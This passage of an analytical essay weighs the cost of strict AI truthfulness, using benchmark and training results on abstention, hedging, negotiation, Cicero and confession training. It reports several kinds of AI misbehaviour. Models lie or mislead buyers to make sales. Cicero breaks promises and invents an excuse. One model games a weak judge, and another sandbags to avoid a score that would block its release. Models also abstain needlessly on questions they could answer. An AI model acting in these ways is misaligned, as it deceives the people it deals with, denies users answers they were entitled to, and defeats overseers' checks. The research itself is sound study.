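| Rule | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Score, $k=0$ | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0 | 69.5 | 39 | −22 |
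| Answer if over 50% sure | 65.5 | 14.5 | 20 | 65.5 | 51 | 22 |
| Answer if over 75% sure | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 47.5 | 45 | 40 |
| Answer only if certain | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 75 per cent rule lowers the score by 22 points under ordinary grading, where $k=0$, but raises it by 62 points when a mistake loses 3 points.

As the system gets more cautious, it gives up more right answers for each mistake it avoids. Dropping the 20 least certain questions loses 4 right answers and avoids 16 wrong ones. Dropping the next 30 loses 18 right answers and avoids 12 wrong ones. Dropping the last 50 loses 47.5 right answers and avoids 2.5 wrong ones, and the system then answers nothing. A literal ban on false statements would require that last step, but Evans and colleagues' ban on negligent falsehoods would not, because it allows a false statement that the system had good reason to think was true.

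The loss also depends on how well the system can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that could answer the same 69.5 questions correctly, but gave every answer a 69.5 per cent chance of being right, would never answer under the 75 per cent rule. If it could identify exactly which answers were right, it would abstain only on the wrong ones, and the rule would remove no correct answers.

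### Why models guess

Language models often state invented facts with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this persists partly because developers train and compare models on tests with ordinary grading, where a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero. Under that grading, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

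Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. A model that signals its uncertainty will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

Better training can't remove all guesswork, because some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its initial training. A truthful model has to abstain or hedge on questions like these, unless it can look up the answer.

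They propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. The penalty comes from rearranging the answering rule above. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but the formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold lets a model adjust to it. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will score higher at some penalties and a bold one at others.

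OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. The newer model therefore gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. It ranks below o4-mini on accuracy alone, but ranks above it if a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.04.

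That is an unusually good trade-off, and it may make abstention look better than it is. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison doesn't show how many right answers o4-mini would have lost by abstaining more. The newer model was also far from cautious. It was right on only 46 per cent of the questions it answered, so with $k=1$ it would have scored better by answering none of them.

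Reasoning before answering may help a model identify questions it can't answer correctly. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason at length, left more questions unanswered than two models that don't. But o4-mini, which also reasons, hardly ever abstained.

### How often current models abstain

The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so $k=1$. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

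The leading models have improved a great deal since then. The table combines results from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Each model had the highest net score at the time, and the last two columns are calculated from that score and the share of right answers.

| Model | Version of the test | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly answered (%) |
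|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 54 | 41 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (August 2026) | Original | 65 | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | Revised | 79 | 12 | 9 |

The revised test omits questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the latest gain is larger than it looks. Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers than Fable 5 and also declines fewer questions. It can answer more questions correctly, so it would lose fewer useful answers under a rule against false statements.

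Fable 5.2 still guesses often, giving wrong answers to about 57 per cent of the questions it fails to get right. Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate and puts it at 4 per cent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Neither version has one of the three highest net scores, so each can get at most about 65 per cent of the questions right and must leave roughly a third or more without a full answer. On these figures, Gemini 4 would be the better choice only if a wrong answer lost at least 1.3 points. It is unclear how much of the gap in right answers comes from Gemini declining to answer, since it might have got fewer right even if it had attempted every question.

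A low hallucination rate means little on its own, because a model can reach zero by never answering. In August 2026 a model with only about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues wanted abstention to count in the main rankings, and this has started to happen. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that version 5.0 of the firm's overall index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10 per cent and the avoidance of hallucination 5 per cent. Under these weights, a model can lose points by replacing an abstention with a right answer. If Fable 5.2 did this once in every 100 questions, its accuracy would rise from 79 to 80 per cent. But its 12 wrong answers would then make up 60 per cent of its remaining failures instead of 57, which would worsen its hallucination score enough to lower its weighted total slightly. The net score avoids this problem by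 subtracting points for mistakes.

### Training a model to abstain

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough to make it abstain when it is unsure. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose 1 to 100 points and that they could abstain. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 per cent sure. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time, while more than 10 per cent of their answers were wrong.

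Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a fixed amount. They trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each with a different penalty, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They then tested each copy on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

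| Penalty in training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | About 0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | About 6 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.75 | 34.4 |

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, wrong answers fell by almost half and accuracy fell by one point. Raising the penalty to 10 reduced right answers by another 24.7 points and wrong answers by only 3.5 points, a loss of about seven right answers for each wrong one avoided. That is a large loss, but it is within what the designers chose to accept, since a penalty of 10 makes it worth losing up to ten right answers to avoid one wrong one.

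In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions and varied the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns $r$, the model should answer when it thinks its chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with access to retrieved documents. The share of right answers can be calculated from the other two figures.

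| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold (%) | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero is best. But they measure truthfulness by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, and a reward of zero is designed for that measure. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model with the positive reward scores best, at 3.1 per 100 questions, compared with −1.6 for a reward of zero and −23 for the negative reward. The best reward therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does.

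They also trained the same model with an ordinary reward that treated abstentions and wrong answers alike. It learned to almost never abstain, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument, and got 60.3 per cent of answers right and 39.5 per cent wrong. The model trained with a reward of zero had a rate of right answers 3.7 percentage points lower and a rate of wrong answers 20.1 points lower.

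The trade-off was worse on MuSiQue, a set of questions that were unlike those in training and require combining several facts. Training the model to abstain reduced its right answers from 26.1 to 15.0 per cent, a loss of more than two fifths, and its wrong answers from 73.7 to 15.9 per cent. A user who wanted as many right answers as possible and could easily check them would prefer the model that guesses.

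### Abstaining more than the rule requires

The answering rule loses some right answers by design. Systems also lose right answers when they abstain on questions they should have answered.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that this depends heavily on the model. It used the same rewards as Wei and colleagues on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Before training and with no option to abstain, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model got 67.5 per cent right and a 2-billion-parameter Granite model got 46.8 per cent.

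| Reward for abstaining | Qwen right (%) | Qwen wrong (%) | Qwen abstained (%) | Granite right (%) | Granite wrong (%) | Granite abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| 0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| +0.3 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

At a reward of 0.3, Qwen's share of right answers had fallen by 19.5 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 22.2, while Granite had stopped answering. At that reward, a model should answer only if it is at least 65 per cent likely to be right. About 71 per cent of the answers Granite still gave at a reward of zero were right, so it probably had some that were good enough to give at 0.3. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance, but Granite's drop is far too large for that.

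Mohamadi and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained a small model on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 20, it learned to abstain on every puzzle, which scores zero. A copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the harsher penalty, so abstaining on everything was a failure of training rather than the best response to the rule. The penalty-10 copy nearly failed in the same way, abstaining on 97 per cent of the easy puzzles early in training before it learned to answer most of them again.

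Training can also fail in the opposite direction. On mathematics problems without multiple-choice options, Granite almost never abstained before training, so reinforcement learning had few abstentions to reward. After training, it got 66 per cent right and 34 per cent wrong, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues trained another copy on examples of abstaining before the reinforcement learning, and it got 35 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. They present this as a good trade because the untrained model got 54 per cent wrong. Compared with the copy that had only reinforcement learning, though, its share of right answers was 31 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 8 points lower.

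*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) counted unnecessary abstentions by comparing each abstention with the answer the same model gave when it had to choose. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model listed the information it needed, rated its confidence in each item, and answered only if the average was at least 0.9. On average, the models declined 12.3 per cent of the questions and would have answered 69 per cent of those correctly.

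Wrong answers fell from 13.1 to 8.9 per cent of all questions, while right answers fell from 86.9 to about 78.6 per cent. The models lost about two right answers for each mistake they avoided, which is worthwhile only if a mistake loses more than 2 points. They did better than chance at choosing which questions to decline, since 31 per cent of those would have produced a mistake, compared with 13 per cent of all questions.

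On a harder test, abstaining lost far fewer right answers for each wrong answer it prevented. Five of the models also answered 300 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, without any options to choose from. Wrong answers fell by 13.8 points, from 41.2 to 27.4 per cent, while right answers fell by only about 3 points. When a model is often wrong, most of the answers it withholds are wrong, whereas a model that is nearly always right has few mistakes to prevent and many right answers to lose. An agent that is nearly always right is in a similar position when it has to ask a fallible person for permission.

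Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a system that combined an instruction to abstain with an automatic check. The check blocked an answer if the model gave different answers when asked again, or if too little of the answer came from the supplied text. With GPT-4o, the system declined all 40 questions that it should have declined and one of the ten it could have answered. Ten questions is a small sample, and GPT-4o is an old model. The instruction caused the unnecessary abstention, since the check used on its own let all ten answers through. But when two supplied sources disagreed, the check let through a confident answer based on just one of them 70 per cent of the time.

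### Effects on other skills

Teaching a model to be truthful can also make it worse at unrelated work. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an extra layer for a language model on answers that people or other models had rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They could then turn that layer's influence up or down. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

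| Strength of the added layer | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 56.4 | 82.2 |
| 1 (as trained) | 58.4 | 72.7 |
| 2 (twice as strong) | 61.1 | 65.5 |

A gain of 4.7 points in truthfulness came with a loss of 16.7 points in mathematics. But the researchers trained for generally preferred answers, not for a rule against false statements, and avoiding falsehoods does not in itself make arithmetic harder. The effect also varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score rose from 57.0 to 60.7 at the trained strength and fell below 57.0 only when the researchers doubled that strength. The loss looks like the kind of side effect that careless safety training causes and better methods can reduce.

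Wei and colleagues' results support that reading. After their model learned to abstain on factual questions, it solved 84.6 per cent of the GSM8K mathematics problems, up from 83.0 per cent. They also tried R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to copy "I don't know" as the correct answer to questions it can't answer. That model declined 91.3 per cent of the mathematics problems and solved 2.4 per cent. It was abstaining on problems it could previously solve, but this explains only part of the drop, because training the model to copy answers without any abstentions also reduced its score, to 16.3 per cent.

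### Hedging instead of abstaining

An unsure system can hedge instead, for example by giving about a 60 per cent chance that the last bus leaves at 23:40. This can satisfy a rule against false statements even if the bus leaves at 23:10, because the system has only claimed a probability. The claim is sound if the system is calibrated, meaning that 60 per cent of the answers it gives with 60 per cent confidence are right.

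Hedging lets each user apply their own threshold. In the example of 100 questions, the 75 per cent rule withholds 30 answers that each have a 60 per cent chance of being right. For a user who loses half a point per mistake, those answers are worth $18 - 0.5 \times 12 = 12$ points. A user who loses 3 points per mistake can ignore them and lose only the time spent reading. With abstention, the developer has to choose one threshold for both users.

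Calibration isn't enough to make a hedge useful. A system that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 69.5 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't help anyone tell the good answers from the bad ones. Some accurate hedges are also pointless. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that says its guess at somebody's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

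Models' stated confidence levels are still fairly crude. In Şenol's main test, raising the required confidence from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the share of questions answered only from 94.5 to 93.7 per cent, because most of the ratings were near the top of the scale. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained to abstain with one trained to state its confidence, using a cut-off to decide which of the second model's answers counted. The two did equally well when mistakes carried no penalty, but the model trained to abstain scored higher whenever they did. For now, hedging recovers only part of what it would if the stated confidence were perfectly calibrated. It also helps only users who take notice of it, and some prefer a confident answer.

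In longer answers, a system can leave out a doubtful detail or make it less precise. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, has only a 36 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. For a 75 per cent chance, each claim would have to be about 98.6 per cent likely to be true. Declining to write the biography would be a large loss, but the system can avoid that by, for example, writing that someone was born in the autumn instead of guessing the day.

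### Passing the question on

An abstention can also be a signal to try something else. Suppose the system in the example passes the 50 questions it declines to a slower, stronger model, which is 90 per cent sure of its answers to 20 of them and declines the rest. Together they give 65.5 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones. The 75 per cent rule then loses 4 right answers instead of 22, with the added expense of running the second model 50 times.

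Looking things up has a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues gave their Llama model retrieved documents, its abstentions fell from 45 to 24 per cent of the questions in their main test, and its correct answers rose from 38.7 to 56.6 per cent. Wrong answers also rose, from 16.3 to 19.4 per cent. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because under ordinary grading a model still gains from guessing when its search finds nothing.

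Mohamadi and colleagues passed questions along a chain of their own models, starting with the most cautious. Whenever a model abstained, the next most cautious one tried. On MATH, the chain got 90.0 per cent right and used an average of 1.58 models per problem. The single model trained without a penalty got 88.6 per cent, so the chain recovered all the accuracy lost to abstention. But the last model in the chain almost never abstains, so nearly all of the remaining 10 per cent must be wrong answers, and most of the protection against false statements is lost. A developer could keep more of that protection by ending the chain earlier, or by showing users which model answered. The most cautious model's answers were right about 96 per cent of the time.

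They also asked the same model the question again after it abstained, since its reasoning varies between attempts. On the logic puzzles, this raised the share of right answers from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent for the model trained with a penalty of 1. Each new attempt can also produce a mistake, so a developer has to limit the number of attempts if false statements matter more than missing answers.

As a last resort, the system can pass the question to a human expert. Mohamadi and colleagues expect this to be more valuable than passing questions between models. An expert may know things that no model in the chain does. The user then has to wait for a reply, as an agent waits for approval, and the system can pass on only as many questions as the expert has time to answer.

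## Which tasks get harder for an AI that may never mislead?

A traveller who asks when the last bus leaves wants a true answer, so a rule against false statements only stops the AI from guessing. In other tasks, a false or misleading statement would help somebody. A seller gains if a buyer believes that a worn gearbox is sound, and a patient may feel better if told that a scar hardly shows. An AI that can't say these things will do worse at some tasks, but the loss may fall on the user, on the operator (the company or person that deploys the AI), or only on someone who wanted to cheat.

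In an invented example, a car is worth £3,000 to its seller and £4,000 to a buyer. At an honest price of £3,500, each gains £500. If the seller's AI agent persuades the buyer that the car is as good as new and sells it for £9,000, the seller gains £6,000 and the buyer loses £5,000. The sale creates £1,000 of value either way, and the lie only moves £5,500 from the buyer to the seller. A ban on lying therefore costs the agent's operator the same amount that it saves the other party.

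A ban on misleading buyers can even help sellers. Evans and colleagues point out that buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay enough for the good ones. Suppose half the cars for sale are like the one above, worth £4,000 to buyers, and the other half are worth £8,000 to their owners and £10,000 to buyers. Buyers will pay at most the average, £7,000, so nobody sells a good car. An agent that buyers knew to be truthful could vouch for a good car and make possible a sale that leaves the two sides £2,000 better off in total.

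### Silence, stories and secrets

The standard that Evans and colleagues propose forbids false statements but not true statements that mislead, and it almost never obliges an AI to reveal anything. They would like AI systems to avoid misleading statements too, but consider that goal too vague to enforce. Instead, they expect users to ask follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would think the AI had been misleading. An AI sales agent asked this would have to answer truthfully or refuse, and a refusal would put many buyers off.

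An AI can still write fiction with very little loss under this standard. If it announces that it is about to tell a story, the sentences that follow are not false in that context. The same kind of notice can cover role play and the simplified explanations teachers give to children. But the notice wouldn't cover a falsehood told a week after the story seemed to have ended. An AI playing a doctor in a drama would presumably have to step out of the part if the user sincerely asked about a real symptom.

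A notice doesn't help when a falsehood works only if the listener believes it. Evans and colleagues concede that their standard would rule out some beneficial falsehoods like this, including white lies, lies that protect a whistleblower's identity, and a psychiatrist's lie to stop a patient doing harm. They also accept that people who trust an AI will be more likely to act on what it says, so its rare falsehoods could do more damage.

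An AI can protect a secret by staying silent, but only if it does so consistently. Suppose employees ask a company's assistant every month whether redundancies are planned, and the true answer is no in nine months out of ten. If the assistant says so in those nine months and declines to comment in the tenth, everybody will know that redundancies are planned. To keep the secret, it has to decline every month, so the employees miss nine true and reassuring answers. A spokesperson willing to lie in the tenth month could have given those answers, but the lie would have harmed the people about to lose their jobs.

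For the remaining cases, Evans and colleagues suggest tightly controlled exceptions, such as undercover police work under a court order. The AI would still have to be truthful about the general circumstances in which it might say something false. A company could do something similar by telling its staff that an AI will send them fake scam emails during the year, without saying when.

### Selling and persuading

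*AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured the conflict between truthfulness and success in 60 scenarios where an AI agent had a goal and knew a fact that could get in the way. For example, an agent for a public health department had to win support for a flu vaccine that, in the scenario, didn't work and caused serious heart problems in 5 per cent of people. GPT-4o played the person asking questions and also judged whether each agent had been truthful, had told a partial lie by hiding or dodging the fact, or had stated something false. Its verdicts matched the majority of human raters 85 per cent of the time. The table shows four of the six models.

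| Model | Goal score (%) | Truthful (%) | Partial lie (%) | False statement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 40.9 | 52.9 | 6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 73.3 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8 | 30.5 | 38.9 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.9 | 6.5 | 63.4 | 29.8 |

The models that lied most did not score higher, but they also differed in general ability, so comparing them is a poor way to measure how honesty affects performance. It is better to compare the same model with and without an instruction to make honesty the top priority. In scenarios about material gains, such as selling something, instructions to be honest or to lie changed GPT-4o's goal score by as much as 15 per cent, with the instruction to be honest lowering it. The changes were much smaller in scenarios about protecting a reputation or sparing someone's feelings.

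How much an operator loses depends on how strict the rule is. A rule against false statements would have affected only the 6 per cent of GPT-4o's conversations in which it stated a falsehood, while a ban on misleading people would have affected nearly 60 per cent.

The goal score also measures only how far the operator got what it wanted. In the vaccine scenario, a lower score means fewer people support a harmful treatment. Most of the measured loss therefore falls on the operator, and the other party often gains from it. Honesty didn't always lower the score. In one scenario, an agent had to persuade a tenant who disliked noise to renew a lease just before building work. The agent disclosed the work, offered a discount and flexible terms, and got the renewal.

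Better methods may reduce the operator's loss. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), an AI sales agent spent three rounds trying to sell a product with known flaws to a fixed AI buyer. Different personality prompts made it more honest or better at selling, but not both. The researchers then steered the model directly towards honesty. This reduced the agent's sales, but it generally still sold more than agents made equally honest by prompts alone.

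### Comforting people

Silence is a poor substitute for a white lie, because someone who asks whether their new haircut looks good and hears "no comment" will take that as a no. A truthful AI can still choose which true things to mention and how kindly to put them, which may be why honesty made so little difference in Su and colleagues' scenarios about feelings.

Training a model to comfort people can make it less accurate even when nobody wants it to say anything false. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes instructions for rewriting a model's answers to add empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings while keeping every factual detail the same. Models trained to be warm still became less reliable and more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. One possible explanation is that a model that learns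 to validate feelings starts to validate beliefs as well.

This finding shows that warmth reduces accuracy. It doesn't show how much warmth a strictly truthful model would lose, and the two losses need not be equal. The user bears the loss in either case. Someone who asks an AI for comfort about a lump under their skin gets less comfort from a truthful answer, but a false answer would hurt them.

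### Bargaining

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a bag of rice that a seller could sell elsewhere for \$1 and a buyer could buy elsewhere for \$2. Any price in between leaves both better off. If the seller falsely claims to need \$1.80 and the buyer believes it, the price might rise from \$1.50 to \$1.80, which moves 30 cents from the buyer to the seller. But if the buyer could get the rice elsewhere for \$1.70, the same bluff prevents the sale, and they miss out on a combined gain of 70 cents. A truthful seller can't bluff, but it can decline to discuss the lowest price it would accept.

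Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods. For up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message, and a deal closed when the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price. In some games only one side knew the other's limit. Another model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, so a rule against false statements would have allowed much of this behaviour.

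In theory, the better-informed side should take most of the benefit from a deal, but the opposite happened with all five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers who knew the buyer's limit got 29 per cent of the available gain, while the uninformed buyers got 70 per cent. The uninformed side opened with tougher offers, and the informed side gave way sooner. When GPT-5.2 agents bargained without messages, the informed sellers did better, and the uninformed buyers' lead shrank by about half. Strict truthfulness would probably have reduced these sellers' gains only slightly, although the study did not test truthful sellers.

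Training for profit made misleading people more rewarding. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with its own bargaining gains as the only reward. As a seller, it raised prices by 35 to 47 per cent of the available gain, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. With one method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading.

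As a buyer, the trained model negotiated lower prices, but this advantage almost disappeared in a test without messages. A truthfulness rule might remove some of that advantage, though a message can persuade without misleading. When both sides used a jointly trained model, they closed fewer deals, and their combined gains fell by up to 14 per cent of what was available. In a sample game, the trained model's messages were as bland as before and only its offers had changed. Stubborn offers may therefore have caused more of this loss than misleading messages, and a truthfulness rule wouldn't prevent them.

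Models that lied more did slightly better in Zhu, Cui and colleagues' *PieArena* (2026), which used negotiation exercises from business-school courses. A model that lied more than its opponent by one standard deviation, a typical difference between opponents, got a share of the joint gain about 1.9 percentage points larger. This is a correlation, and models that lie more may also bargain harder in other ways. Grok 4 negotiated competitively with a lie rate of about 11 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

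Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. The lie rate of OpenAI's o4-mini-high was 47 per cent in negotiations over price alone and 6 per cent in those over several issues. With several issues, both sides can gain by trading what they care about less, such as a start date, for what they care about more, such as salary. True information about priorities helps them find these trades, so a truthful agent should be at less of a disadvantage in these negotiations than in haggling over price. The tests may also overstate the value of lying, because the agents never faced the same opponent twice.

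### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and then move at the same time, so nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta's Cicero became the first AI agent to play it at a human level. Across 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022).

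*AI Deception* (2023) disputes the claim that Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, was "almost entirely honest". Its examples include a promise that Cicero, playing France, never intended to keep, and several broken deals. Cicero also explained a ten-minute outage with a story about a girlfriend. The claim came from an article in The Conversation, *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*. If it were true, Cicero would be a striking example of an AI that stayed honest with little loss of capability.

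Part of the disagreement is about what makes a promise false. Cicero generated its messages from the moves it was planning, so a message could match its plan when sent but turn out false after the plan changed. Evans and colleagues would count a broken promise as a false statement unless something important and unpredictable had happened since it was made. Finding a better move would hardly qualify, so a truthful player would have to keep the promise anyway, attach conditions to it, or not make it. It would lose some flexibility or some of its allies' trust.

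Cicero would probably have played Diplomacy about as well if it had never misled anyone. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero won nearly all of them, although it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. They also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, with three copies able to send messages in each game. The best form of communication gained only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than random messages did, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more.

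Honesty does little to reduce an agent's performance if the agent gains little from talking, as seems to have been true of Cicero. An agent whose whole job is to persuade people has no strategic advantage to make up for what it loses by being honest. Diplomacy is also zero-sum, so Cicero's opponents gained whatever it lost by being honest.

### Putting honesty in a separate report

Some researchers have tried to avoid the conflict by asking for honesty in a separate output and leaving the reward for the main answer unchanged. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write a confession after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions and policies that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That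 score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating is rewarded for the admission without losing any reward for its answer.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of the crime. In their example, a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the tests, so it earns more reward by fooling them. The judge of the confession may be just as easy to fool, in which case the judge would also believe a denial half of the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the judge accepts a true admission more than half of the time, the model does best to confess.

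The same arithmetic shows why confessions don't make the main answer truthful. Fooling the tests still has a 50 per cent chance of earning the reward, while honest work has only 10 per cent, so training still favours cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it".

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks that tempt a model to misbehave. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases. The share of its misbehaviour that it hid therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. It hid about one instance in eleven if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and nearly half of the instances if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

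In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. Asked to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, the model learned to fool the judge by adding "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As its answers got worse, its confessions got more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure.

Barak and colleagues found that further training made full confessions more common on most tests, but apparently less common on a test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). On that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to avoid a score that would prevent its release. They also warn that a model may confess only to what people think to ask about. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objected that a false "this is fine" is as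 hard to check as the original answer. If so, confessions will be least reliable on work that people can't check themselves.

Confession training could reduce performance on the main answer even though it leaves that answer's reward unchanged, because it changes the weights that produce the answer, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out. That method puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights that stays off while the model writes its main answer, so the adapter can't make the answer worse or more truthful.

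Asking for a separate report may add nothing by itself. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol model 100 logs in which an agent had requested data that never arrived, and followed each log with a question that only the missing data could answer. In one condition, the model also had to write a structured record with a place for unresolved problems. The table shows how the model dealt with the missing data in its main answer.

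| Request | Left it out (%) | Mentioned it but still answered (%) | Declined to answer because of it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Structured record | 70 | 26 | 4 |

The model mentioned the gap in both the record and the main answer in 30 cases, and in neither in the other 70. Plainly asking for honesty in the main answer worked far better, and it caused no false alarms in 100 matching logs where the data had arrived. The figures in the last column are uncertain because human checks often contradicted the AI judge's ratings. Rocchia's model wasn't trained to write such records, so the result doesn't show that trained confessions would fail in the same way.

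Confessions are also of limited use in selling and bargaining because the other party doesn't normally see them. A developer can request one after a sale, but by then the buyer has paid for the car. The agent may also have nothing to confess, because a confession covers how well it followed its instructions and policies, and its operator may have told it to keep quiet about the gearbox. Showing buyers the confession before the sale would protect them, but the operator would then lose the sales that depended on the buyer not knowing.

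## Would competition erode these properties?

An operator that shows buyers an honest confession before a sale may lose that sale to a competitor that doesn't. AI developers face similar pressure. If myopia, corrigibility or strict truthfulness makes a product slower or less persuasive, a developer that gives up the property may take customers from one that keeps it.

Suppose two firms sell similar AI agents, and each has to decide whether to keep one of these properties. The table shows what a firm earns in a year.

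| | Its rival keeps the property | Its rival drops the property |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps the property | 10 | 5 |
| The firm drops the property | 14 | 9 |

A firm earns 4 points more by dropping the property, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop it and earn 9 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. With a penalty of 5 for dropping the property, a firm that drops it earns 9 instead of 14 if its rival keeps it, and 4 instead of 9 if its rival drops it. In both cases, the firm would earn 1 point more by keeping it.

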